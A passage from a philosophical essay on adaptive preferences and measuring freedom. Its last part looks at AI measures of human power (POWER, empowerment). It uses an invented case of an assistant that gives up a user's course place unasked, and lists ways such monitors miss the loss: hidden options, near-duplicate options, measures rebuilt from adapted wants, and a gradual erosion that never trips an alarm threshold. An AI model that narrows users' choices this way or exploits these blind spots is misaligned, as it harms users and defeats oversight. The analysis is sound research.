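If she waits, it would help to know what she doubts. If she distrusts the owner, a written contract might be enough. If she thinks women can't mould bricks, she may need to see one do it. The economist Gary Becker argued that women and minorities often invest too little in their own training because others have taught them that they can't succeed. They then become less productive, which seems to confirm the prejudice. Baber can call this a false belief that leaves the underlying preference intact. But if a woman has believed it since childhood, correcting it may take much more than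 giving her a leaflet.

Khader would want to know more before calling any of Jayamma's preferences adaptive, because her definition depends on whether the preference is harmful and whether the person would probably want something else in better conditions. Jayamma's decision to stay at the kiln does not obviously qualify. The work was regular, unlike farm or construction work, and she could bring her children with her. She may have made a reasonable trade-off between her health and her family's income.

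Khader gives a harder example of such a trade-off. A woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing would anger him and she could lose his income and her physical safety. An aid worker who concluded that she didn't value her health would be badly mistaken. Teaching her to value it more would achieve nothing, whereas a separate income and a safe place to live might change what she did. A preference based on misinformation can also look adapted. Baber mentions people who believe that genital cutting promotes good hygiene. If a mother stops supporting the practice as soon as she learns that this is false, her preference was the result of a factual mistake, not adaptation.

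Jayamma's tolerance of her husband's spending is a better candidate for an adaptive preference. His spending left her to support the children on a very low wage, and Nussbaum writes that this did not strike her as wrong. To show that her tolerance was adaptive in Khader's sense, we would need reason to think that she would have objected if she had earned enough to leave him, or had known households that shared their money. We might check whether other women in the settlement began to object when their prospects improved.

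Khader also thinks that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to seek their own good in some parts of life but not in others. Jayamma fits this description. Nussbaum calls her "a great defender of her bodily integrity", and she refused to become a servant, yet she accepted lower pay than the men. Someone who wanted to help her could start from the unfairness she already recognised.

That is roughly how Khader thinks outsiders should intervene. They should begin with only a vague idea of what people need to flourish, then work out with the women what flourishing requires locally and which changes would help. She thinks this answers most of the charge of paternalism, because the women help to choose both the aims and the methods, but she admits that people who still reject their own flourishing after such a discussion are a difficult case for her theory.

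She also doesn't assume that more money or more choices will always help. A woman who starts to earn may face more violence from a husband who resents it. An aid organisation that counted only her income, or the jobs open to her, would still record a success. The woman needs both the income and protection from the violence.

### Whether it matters that she adapted

Khader's view that people with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous fits Jayamma. On Nussbaum's account, Jayamma knew exactly why she did not bother to complain, so she would probably pass Colburn's test of covert influence. Khader's practical reason for leaving autonomy out of the definition is that calling a woman's preference non-autonomous might encourage officials to ignore her. This reason is weaker, because the description might be true even if it had that effect.

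Nussbaum's own examples give some support to Dorsey's claim that adaptation is a red herring. The would-be opera singer adapted and nothing went wrong. The women in Andhra Pradesh were in a bad situation, but they had never had clean water and may not have given up any desire. To test the claim on Jayamma's case, we could imagine two women who carry the same bricks for the same pay, under the same ban on promotion. One used to want a moulder's job and gave up hope, while the other never thought of it. If their employer owes both women the same, the change in the first woman's wants can't be the source of his obligation. On Dorsey's view, help should address whatever else was wrong, such as the ban, a false belief or a lack of food.

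That seems right as an account of what the employer owes them. The change still matters to an investigator, because the woman who gave up hope might be able to say when and why she did. The investigator could learn, for example, that a foreman once laughed at her for asking.

The philosopher David Enoch argues that an adapted preference is suspect when an injustice caused it. Suppose that one woman stops wanting to be a moulder because the owner bars women from the job, and another stops wanting it after she injures her wrist in an accident that was nobody's fault. Both have adapted, and both may be equally content. On Enoch's view, only the first woman's preference is suspect, so the owner can't use her contentment to defend the bar that produced it. To confirm that her preference is suspect, we would have to show that the bar was unjust and that it caused her lack of interest. If women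 at otherwise similar kilns without a bar were much keener on moulding, that would be good evidence that the bar was the cause. But comparing kilns can't settle whether the bar was unjust, which is a moral question.

However, a test that discredited every preference with an unjust cause would discredit too many. Vasanti now helps other battered women report their cases to the police, and she told Nussbaum that women's strength is born from their pain. Her husband's violence is probably part of the reason she wants to do this work, but that is no reason to distrust her preference. So an account like Enoch's has to specify when an unjust cause discredits a preference. One possibility is that it does so only when the preference helps to keep the injustice going, as Jayamma's acceptance of the wage structure may have done and Vasanti's work does not.

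Nussbaum, Baber and Khader could all support opening the moulding jobs to women, and so could someone who accepted Dorsey's or Enoch's view. They would disagree more about what to do if Jayamma turned the job down. Baber would check whether she believed the offer was real, Khader would want to talk with her about what she hoped for, and Nussbaum would let her decide once she had a real choice. None of them would have to accept her refusal as a reason to keep the job closed to the other women who carry bricks.

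## The contented slave: measuring freedom by options instead of wants

Opening the moulding jobs would have given Jayamma an option she might never have used. Whether it would have made her freer depends on whether we measure freedom by what people want or by what they could do. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, corrected his definition of freedom on this point.

### Berlin's correction

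In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles that other people put in the way of what a person wants. Suppose a slave wants to leave the estate, marry and rest on Sundays, but his master allows only the rest. If the slave stops wanting to leave or marry, the master no longer blocks anything he wants, so by this definition he is entirely free, even though his master still forbids him to do either.

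Berlin had already noted the danger in the lecture, where he compared the Stoic's retreat from desire to sour grapes. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to love the life he had designed for them. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin therefore stopped defining freedom by actual wants. He argued that a person's freedom depends on which choices are open to him, whether or not he wants to make them. Berlin accepted that learning to want only what one can get might make a person happier or more secure, but denied that it adds to political freedom.

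Freedom is usually pictured as a corridor of doors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, negative liberty is about how many doors are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. A smoker who wants to be rid of the craving can have every door open and still lack positive liberty.

Measuring freedom by options still requires some way to compare them. In a footnote to the lecture, Berlin listed several things that matter besides the number of options, including how hard each is to realise and how important it is in the person's plan of life. Including importance brings back the problem he wanted to remove. If the slave has built his plan of life around the estate, the locked gate will matter little to that plan, and by that criterion it will hardly reduce his freedom.

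### Elster's reply

Elster took up Berlin's problem in the part of *Sour grapes* on power, freedom and welfare. He agreed that a slave can't become free by giving up his wants, but he still thought wants should play a role, since being free to do something one cares about seems to matter more than being free to do something one would never want to do. He proposed counting only the things that a person is free to do and autonomously wants to do, weighted by their importance.

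The measure now scores the contented slave correctly. He is allowed to rest on Sundays and wants nothing else, but if the locked gate has shaped his wants, they are not autonomous, and his satisfaction adds nothing to his freedom.

Elster also argued that options a person doesn't want can be evidence that the wants she does have are her own. If the slave knows he could leave and still wants to stay, his wish to stay can't be a response to being unable to leave. This works only for options that the person knows about, and it doesn't rule out that her wants come from habit.

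Elster's measure gives an odd result at the moment of emancipation. Suppose a new law frees the slave on Monday, and it takes him a year to develop any wish that slavery did not shape. He has no autonomous wants on Monday, so his measured freedom is still zero, although he can now leave and nobody may bring him back. The measure also depends on knowing which wants are autonomous, which Elster has difficulty saying. Berlin's revised definition handles the emancipation case better because it counts the slave's options instead of his wants.

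### Pleasing the master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that Berlin should have gone further. Berlin stopped measuring freedom by actual wants because a person can't free himself just by adapting to whoever controls the doors. Pettit pointed out that a slave can also adapt by flattering his master into opening the doors. If changing his wants doesn't make the slave free, Pettit thinks, flattery doesn't either. In Pettit's view, a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to close the doors, even someone who would use it kindly.

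Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference have a good answer to part of this problem. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that we should look at combinations of actions. A slave who can leave only if he flatters his master can flatter and leave, flatter and stay, or speak his mind and stay, but he can't speak his mind and leave. A free man can do all four, so the slave counts as less free without any new definition.

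The answer is weaker when the master is so good-natured that he would let the slave go whatever the slave said. All four combinations are then open. Carter and Kramer can still reply that the master might change his mind or die, and that freedom depends partly on how likely the options are to stay open. A 5% chance each year that the estate passes to a cruel heir adds up to about a 64% chance over twenty years. Pettit would say that the slave is unfree even if the risk is zero, because he depends on another person's will.

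That last disagreement is hard to settle, but it matters little to someone trying to detect a hidden constraint. A list of a person's current options is incomplete unless it also records who could take them away and what the person has to do to keep them.

### Why three simple rules lead to counting

Economists have tried to state exactly when one set of options offers more freedom than another. In the usual method, as Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy describe it, all the options a person can choose from make up an opportunity set. The options might be bundles of goods, political candidates or lawful activities. The economist chooses axioms, which are conditions that a ranking of these sets by how much freedom they offer should meet, and works out which rankings meet them.

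The best-known result comes from *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, which the economists Pattanaik and Xu first published in 1990. A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ~ B means that each offers at least as much as the other, and A ≻ B means that A offers strictly more. The relation ≽ must be transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It must also satisfy the following three axioms.

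| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between no-choice situations | If a person has only one option, she has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is | {x} ~ {y} for all x and y |
| Strict monotonicity | Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y differ |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare | If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} |

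Each looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

Ana's evenings illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {choir} ~ {swimming}. Adding the library to both sides gives {choir, library} ~ {swimming, library}. The first axiom also gives {library} ~ {home}, and adding swimming to both sides gives {library, swimming} ~ {home, swimming}. By transitivity, {choir, library} ~ {home, swimming}, even though these two sets share no options and have only their size in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally.

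Strict monotonicity then implies that larger sets rank higher. Since {choir, library} ≻ {choir}, adding an evening at home to both sets gives {choir, library, home} ≻ {choir, home}. All sets of the same size rank equally, so every set of three ranks above every set of two. The same argument works for larger sets.

The proof doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the contented slave can't raise his score by giving up a wish to leave. Berlin was looking for a measure with this property. But the result also means that a master makes the slave freer if he locks the gate and supplies two new brands of soap, because he removes one option and adds two.

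The independence axiom causes some of the trouble. Suppose Ana can travel only by train or only by red bus, and the two situations count as equal. If we add a blue bus to each, the axiom makes {train, blue bus} equal to {red bus, blue bus}, although the first pair offers two ways to travel and the second offers one way in two colours. Some economists instead measure how different the options in a set are from one another. This solves the bus problem, but it can conflict with counting options, because two very different options may span a wider range than ten similar ones. Someone also has to decide which differences matter, since a difference in colour can be trivial between buses but essential between paints.

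### Three terrible options

Sen objected that three options we regard as terrible do not offer as much freedom as three we regard as excellent. A slave whose master lets him choose among three punishments has as many options as a man choosing among three good jobs, but it would be absurd to call them equally free.

A defender of counting options can reply that Sen confuses how much freedom someone has with how much that freedom is worth. On this view, the slave has as much choice as the other man but has nothing good to choose. The distinction is coherent and preserves the measure, but it makes the measure less useful, because an investigator who wants to know whether a contented person has lost something important needs to know the worth of the options as well as their number.

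Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom, its value for its own sake, from its instrumental value as a means to other things. If freedom has only instrumental value, a set of options is worth exactly as much as the option the person would pick from it. Ana rated the choir at 8, the library at 5 and home at 3, so on this view her three options together were worth 8, and they would still have been worth 8 without the library. Most people who think freedom has intrinsic value are inclined to say that she would have lost a little.

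*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* proposes five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, and argues that they can't all hold. A set of options has some of this value if rational people could disagree about which option is best. A set with only one option has none. Adding an option never reduces the value, and adding one that every rational person would rank below those already there doesn't increase it. Finally, comparisons between sets are transitive.

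The conflict can arise if the condition about inferior options covers anything that everyone would rank below the best option available. Suppose a menu offers burnt rice and burnt pasta, and people reasonably differ about which is less bad. That choice has some intrinsic value, and adding an excellent curry that everyone would prefer can't reduce it. But if the menu starts with only the curry, it offers no choice and so has no such value. Adding the burnt dishes doesn't create any, because nobody would order either while curry was available. The same three-dish menu therefore both has and lacks intrinsic value. One of the conditions must be given up, although each matches an ordinary belief about choice.

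Another approach is to give each option a weight and add the weights up. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* discusses these additive measures alongside counting, the special case in which every option has a weight of one. If leaving the estate weighs 50 and a brand of soap weighs 0.1, the master can't make up for the locked gate by offering a few more brands of soap. But it is hard to see why soap should weigh less than leaving if the weights ignore what anyone wants. And if the weights depend on what the slave wants now, leaving may weigh less than soap because he has lost interest in it.

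Ana's case illustrates the second half of this dilemma, which every option-based measure faces. When she lost the choir, the value of her best option fell from 8 to 5. A year later, she rates the choir at 3 and the library still at 5, so by her present wants her options are worth 5 with or without the choir. The measure no longer shows a loss because the investigator listed the right options but valued them using her adapted preferences.

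### Valuing options by wants a person might have

The economists David Kreps, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Sugden each worked on a way between the two. Instead of ignoring wants or using only present ones, it values a set of options by the wants a person might have:

V(A) = E[max over x in A of u(x, t)]

Here t is a possible taste, and u(x, t) is how good option x would be for someone with that taste. For each taste, we take the value of the best option in the set. The E (for expected value) means that we average these values over all possible tastes, weighting each taste by its probability.

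In 1979, Kreps considered a person who must choose a menu today and a dish from it later, without being sure what she will feel like eating. He showed that if her choices among menus meet a few conditions, such as never preferring a menu to a longer one that includes it, she acts as if she were maximising a sum of this form. In 1995, Arrow proposed using the same idea to explain the value of freedom.

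Suppose there are three tastes Ana might have, with the invented probabilities and ratings below.

| Possible taste | Probability | Choir | Library | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 30% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reader | 40% | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Homebody | 30% | 1 | 3 | 8 |

With all three options, she can get 8 whatever her taste, so V = 8. Without the choir, a singer's best option would be the library at 5, so V = 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. The missing bus therefore lowers V by 0.9, even if she is now a contented homebody. A second library identical to the first would add nothing, because it would never be better than the one she has. Three evenings rated 1 under every taste would give a V of only 1, so Sen's objection doesn't apply to this measure. POWER, a measure from AI research, averages over possible goals in a similar way.

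Both halves of the dilemma are extreme cases of the formula. If we include only Ana's present taste, V is the value of her favourite option, and adaptation can hide the loss. If we instead include one taste for each of n possible options, all equally probable, and each taste rates its own option at 1 and everything else at 0, then V(A) is the number of options in A divided by n. This is counting again, so another brand of soap adds as much as any other option. Between these extremes, the result depends on which tastes the measure includes and how probable it makes them.

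The formula measures the value of options better than it measures freedom of choice. If a comfortable life on the estate has a value of 9 under every taste, a slave with no alternative to it scores 9, more than Ana with her three evenings. Subtracting the value of the best single option would give a person with no choice a score of zero, but adding an option that everyone prefers to the rest would then also reduce the score to zero, as with the curry.

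A related difficulty arises when a person's tastes are well known. If a master is certain that a slave is a reader, he can lock every door except the one to the library, and V stays at 8. Friedrich Hayek wrote that there would be little case for liberty if omniscient people could know our future wants as well as our present ones. The economist Partha Dasgupta objects that this defence makes liberty valuable only for its results. A measure that rewards options because tastes are uncertain has the same limit, since it implies that a person needs fewer options the better someone can predict their tastes.

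### Who decides which tastes are possible

In the example, only singers care about losing the choir, and each of them loses 3, so Ana's expected loss is 3 times the probability that she is a singer. That is 0.9 if the probability is 30%, but 0.15 if it is 5%, and few officials would restore a bus to prevent such a small loss.

The person could supply the probabilities, as in Kreps's theory. This works for someone packing for a holiday, but the contented slave may be certain that he will never want to leave, so his forecast gives zero probability to the taste that would reveal his loss. An economist couldn't infer the probabilities from people's choices of menu either. Doubling all the singer's ratings and halving the probability of being a singer leaves V unchanged for every menu, so the same choices fit both descriptions.

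A survey of the local population would depend less on one person's hopes. But if nobody in a village has ever had the option, nearly everyone may have adapted in the same way. Women who live near kilns that never promote women would rarely mention moulding bricks. Asking people who resemble them and do have the option would be better. The answer then depends on how closely the two groups match, and some restrictions, such as one that covers a whole country, may leave no close match.

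People could also try the options out. In his 1982 essay, Elster considers a policy of systematic experiments that would let people learn about new ways of life without committing to them. He thinks it would leave them better informed but "with less character". In his example, people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would know both town and country but have less substance as persons. This worry seems slight for an evening at a choir, but it is more serious for a religion or a language, because people partly value having grown up inside it.

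Sugden and Peter Jones suggested in 1982 that freedom be measured by the preferences a reasonable person might have. A preference for leaving the estate then counts because a reasonable person could want to leave, whatever the slave or his neighbours think. This test excludes a passion for one colour of soap and includes most of the preferences that matter. But somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a slave-owner might say that no reasonable slave would want to leave a good home. Nussbaum makes a similar judgement when she draws up her list of capabilities.

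Choosing which tastes to include is still a smaller judgement than deciding what is good for the slave. Someone who includes the taste for leaving need not say that leaving would be better, or even probable, only that it is a possibility worth keeping open. She can also publish her range of tastes and test how much the conclusion depends on it. If the slave's loss is large whenever the chance of his wanting to leave exceeds 1%, people who disagree about the exact figure can still agree that he has lost something, but if the loss appears only when the chance exceeds 60%, the conclusion depends on a disputable assumption.

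### Countries where people feel free

The polling company Gallup asks people in most countries whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and the *World Happiness Report* publishes the results. Analysts at Freedom House, an American organisation, score countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties, which is closer to measuring people's options. The table compares the happiness report's 2021 edition, which averages answers from 2018 to 2020, with Freedom House's scores from the same year.

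| Country | Satisfied with their freedom to choose | Freedom House score |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 97% | 11 |
| Finland | 95% | 100 |
| Vietnam | 94% | 19 |
| China | 90% | 9 |
| South Korea | 67% | 83 |
| Greece | 58% | 87 |
| Afghanistan | 38% | 27 |

The table lists countries where the two measures diverge, plus Finland and Afghanistan, where they roughly agree, so it can't show how common divergence is. But it does show that a satisfied answer can reveal little. Suppose we pick Finland or Uzbekistan with equal probability, and a randomly chosen resident says she is satisfied with her freedom. The probability that she is Finnish is 95/(95 + 97), or 49%, almost the same as the 50% before she answered.

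Adaptation is one possible explanation. Gallup's question mentions options, but it measures how satisfied people are with them, so it is still preference-based. An Uzbek who has never thought of standing for parliament may be sincerely satisfied with a life in which she can't do so.

People may also be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly,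 but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments.

If people concealed as much when Gallup asked about their freedom, China's 90% would fall to between 50% and 70%, about the same as Greece and South Korea. That is a guess, since support for the ruling party is a more dangerous subject than one's own life. Afghanistan fits the explanation reasonably well. It was also unfree, but its government was too weak to punish most people for complaining to an interviewer, and most did complain. But they were also living through a war, which would make people unhappy with their choices whether or not they were afraid to say so.

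The third possibility is that Gallup and Freedom House are measuring different things. Most of Freedom House's questions concern elections, courts, the press and the right to organise, and a smaller group concern matters such as where to live and whom to marry. A Greek who says she isn't free to choose what to do with her life may be thinking of her wages. She has a vote and a free press, but she can't afford to leave her parents' flat, and about one in six Greek workers was unemployed in 2020. If so, her answer is better evidence about the economic part of her feasible set than the Freedom House score is. A Vietnamese respondent whose income has doubled may likewise be reporting a real gain in options that Freedom House doesn't score.

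A change of baseline could produce the same pattern, but Uzbekistan's reforms came too late to explain why it ranked first in the world on this question in the happiness report's 2018 edition. That edition covered 2015 to 2017, when the country's Freedom House score was in single digits. Uzbekistan abolished exit visas in 2019, which might have made people interviewed after that feel free compared with a few years earlier.

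People in Greece and South Korea have little to fear from an interviewer and were complaining, so neither fear nor adaptation is needed to explain their answers. The published averages for Uzbekistan, Vietnam and China could reflect fear, adaptation or a different understanding of the question, though the Chinese experiments give reason to suspect fear before adaptation. Better questions could help separate these explanations. If satisfaction with freedom drops sharply in a list experiment, people were hiding their views. If it stays high but most people say they would like to choose their government or criticise it in public, they probably took the general question to be about something else. Adaptation becomes the leading explanation only for people who say, when it is safe to answer, that they don't want those particular freedoms, and some of these people would not have wanted them even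 if they had lived in Finland.

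## An AI assistant that narrows a choice: what each measure records

Gallup's figures are consistent with several explanations because nobody can observe both what a contented respondent is able to do and what she would want if she could do more. The example below is invented, including its numbers, so we can set the options and the wants ourselves and work out exactly what each measure would record.

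Leo wants to take one evening course and asks an AI assistant to enrol him. He values pottery (option A) at 10, Spanish (B) at 6, chess (C) at 4 and bookkeeping (D) at 2. The college is holding a pottery place for him, but the assistant gives it up and Leo can't get it back. He takes Spanish. A few months later he values pottery at only 3.

Suppose we measure his satisfaction by dividing the value of the course he gets by the value of the course he most wants. With the pottery place, his satisfaction would have been 10/10, or 100%. Without it, his satisfaction is 6/10, or 60%. Once he values pottery at 3, Spanish is the course he most wants, and his satisfaction rises to 6/6, or 100%.

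The recovery comes entirely from the denominator, since Leo rates Spanish 6 throughout. His rating of pottery also fell further than necessary, because any rating up to 6 would have returned the satisfaction figure to 100%. Elster treated such overshooting as a sign of adaptation. Leo may instead have visited the studio and found it dull, but the figure would be the same.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, which they defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, works equally well for a person choosing a course:

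POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the person's present situation, and R is a reward function, which gives every situation a score and represents one possible goal. V\*(s, R) is the largest total reward someone could collect from s by acting perfectly. This total discounts rewards by a factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step into the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present situation, which the person can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total over time into an average per step, and E averages the result over the possible reward functions.

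Leo can reach each course in one step, and he stays in whichever he joins. If the best available course has reward m, he collects γm + γ²m + γ³m and so on, which adds up to γm/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves m. His POWER is therefore the reward of the best available course, averaged over the goals he might have. This is the possible-preferences formula from the case of the contented slave, with a particular choice of tastes.

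Suppose each course's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The probability that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1). Leo's POWER is therefore 4/5 (0.80) with four courses and 3/4 (0.75) with three.

This calculation doesn't use Leo's own ratings, so his loss of interest in pottery can't hide the loss of the course. But for the same reason, losing bookkeeping, which he hardly wanted, would have lowered his POWER by just as much. The measure also barely changes when he loses one of many options. If he had 100 courses and lost one, his POWER would fall from 0.9901 to 0.9900.

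### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It involves no goals at all. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

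I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the resulting state S′, or how much an observer learns about the action by seeing the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If Leo requests one of four courses at random, an observer who sees which class he attends can tell which course he requested. Identifying one of four requests takes two yes-or-no questions, so his empowerment is 2 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. With three courses, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

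If only one course were left, or if the assistant enrolled him in a random course no matter what he asked for, his empowerment would be zero and his POWER would be 0.5. A course he had no say in would still have an average reward of 0.5, so in this example a POWER of 0.5 means he has no choice.

| | Value of the course he gets | Course he most wants | Satisfaction | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
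| Before the assistant acts | 10 | Pottery, at 10 | 100% | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| After he loses the pottery place | 6 | Pottery, at 10 | 60% | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| After he loses interest in pottery | 6 | Spanish, at 6 | 100% | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |

Both option-based measures fall when Leo loses the option of pottery, and neither recovers when he stops wanting it. An auditor with the figures from before the assistant acted would therefore find a loss, even though Leo is now perfectly content. With small changes to the story, however, the auditor would find no loss.

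### Four ways to miss the loss

Suppose first that the college still has Leo's pottery place, but the assistant lists only the other three courses. Leo could get into pottery by ringing the college. His POWER stays at 0.80 and his empowerment at 2 bits, because both depend on where his actions could lead, however unlikely he is to take them. POWER assumes that he acts perfectly, which includes making the phone call. For empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that the agent does not actually choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum.

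If Leo knew about the pottery course and assumes it is full, his satisfaction drops to 60% before recovering, and someone who asked him in the first weeks would notice the drop. If he never heard of it, Spanish is the best course he knows of, so his satisfaction is 100% from the start and all three measures stay at their highest values. In this case, like Ana when she didn't know about the choir's rule, Leo has a hidden constraint but no adaptive preference.

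Because of the same insensitivity, the measures also fail to record benefits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI can widen the range of goals people set by bringing up options they would not have thought of, and gives the example of a navigation system that proposes new routes when a road closes. An assistant that told Leo about the pottery course would help him without changing his POWER or his empowerment.

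In the second variation, the assistant gives up the pottery place and then finds five more Spanish classes, which differ from the first only in their textbooks. Leo now has eight options. His POWER rises to 8/9, or 0.89, and his empowerment to 3 bits, both higher than before he lost the pottery place. One extra Spanish class would have returned both measures to their starting values.

POWER is wrong here because it gives each class an independent reward, as if Leo might love Spanish from one book and hate it from another. If all six classes share one reward, POWER returns to 0.75. Empowerment can be corrected with a "sensor", which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes as selecting which parts of the future state count. If the sensor registers only the subject of Leo's course, his empowerment is 1.58 bits again. Both corrections require someone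 to decide which differences matter, as with the red and blue buses.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an extreme case with four possible goals and three time steps. In one arrangement, the person can reach any one of the goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. In the other, every goal is blocked, but at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or leave them alone. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the second arrangement.

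The third variation changes the goals. POWER can average over any distribution of reward functions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which one we use. If we replace the uniform rewards with Leo's own ratings, adaptation can hide the loss, as it did with Ana's choir. Losing pottery counts as a loss of 4 by his original ratings and as no loss by his adapted ones.

Averaging old and new ratings only delays the fall in recorded loss. The recorded loss is 4 times the weight on the old ratings. If the assistant halves that weight every month, the loss falls from 4 to 2 after one month, 1 after two months, and about 0.001 after a year.

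Empowerment doesn't use ratings, but the same problem can arise if the designer uses ratings to define the outcomes. Suppose the designer lists separately only the courses that Leo rates at 4 or more, and groups the rest as "other". With his original ratings, the outcomes are pottery, Spanish, chess and other, so losing pottery lowers his empowerment by 0.42 bits. With his adapted ratings, pottery is grouped with bookkeeping under "other". There are then three outcomes whether or not pottery is available, so losing it doesn't change his empowerment.

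Finally, the auditor may start measuring too late. If the first measurement comes after Leo has lost both the place and his interest in it, the readings stay at 100%, 0.75 and 1.58 bits.

Resetting the baseline every month has a similar effect. Suppose Leo starts with 20 courses and loses one a month until four are left, while a monitor raises an alarm if his POWER falls by more than 5% in any month. Going from n courses to n − 1 lowers POWER by a fraction of 1/n², so the largest monthly fall, from five courses to four, is 4%. The alarm never sounds, although his POWER has fallen by 16% in total and he has lost four-fifths of his courses.

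| | POWER, first and last reading | Empowerment, first and last reading |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives up the pottery place | 0.80, 0.75 | 2 bits, 1.58 bits |
| Pottery stays open but the assistant never mentions it | 0.80, 0.80 | 2 bits, 2 bits |
| The assistant gives up pottery and adds five Spanish classes | 0.80, 0.89 | 2 bits, 3 bits |
| The assistant gives up pottery, and the designer rebuilds the measure from adapted wants | No difference between having pottery and not having it | No difference between having pottery and not having it |
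| The auditor starts after the assistant has given up pottery | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.58 bits, 1.58 bits |

In each row, Leo ends up 100% satisfied.

### Assistants that maximise empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes an AI assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their control over the environment, and leaves them to pursue their own goal. The assistant doesn't guess what the goal is. The method is meant to avoid a common failure in which an assistant guesses wrongly and then helps with the wrong thing. In tests with real users, it did not do better than an assistant that already knew the goal.

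Their assistant doesn't estimate Leo's wants, so it can't be misled when those wants adapt. But it has no frozen baseline and no model of which courses he knows about, and it doesn't distinguish a pottery class from another Spanish textbook.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate, so Du and colleagues used a stand-in. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the stand-in depends on the variance of the final states that random behaviour would reach. This can reward removing an option. Suppose the designer records outcomes as positions on a line, with Spanish at 0, pottery at 1, chess at 2 and bookkeeping at 3. Removing pottery, which is near the middle, raises the variance from 1.25 to 1.56. If the courses had different positions, removing pottery might lower the variance.

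Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, approximate empowerment with representations learned by a neural network. They acknowledge what may be the main risk, that maximising empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits their capacity to pursue others. If Leo commits himself to pottery for the year, his future options drop from four to one and his empowerment from 2 bits to zero. An assistant that maximised only his later empowerment would keep putting off the enrolment. Myers and colleagues also warn that the method could go wrong if the assistant can restrict the information in its own observations.

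Even an assistant that preserved Leo's empowerment perfectly might never give him what he asked for. If it enrolled him in chess whenever he requested pottery, and in pottery whenever he requested chess, his empowerment would still be 2 bits, because his class would still reveal his request. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Siddharth Reddy and others had made the same point about interfaces with scrambled keys. A user who worked out the swap could compensate for it, but the measure gives the assistant no reason to tell him.

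These problems also arise outside contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was scrambled. They ranked the states twice, once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

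### Fixing the range of goals

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric does use goals, but it doesn't try to learn which ones a person has. It sums over a broad set of possible goals:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If Leo can get any of the four courses for certain, W is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the assistant honours each request only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and W is zero.

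When the assistant gives up the pottery place, W falls to 1.58 bits, as empowerment does. W has an advantage over empowerment in two of the other cases. If the possible goals are the four subjects, all six Spanish classes attain the same goal, so W stays at 1.58 bits. Leo's loss of interest in pottery also leaves W unchanged if the set of goals is fixed.

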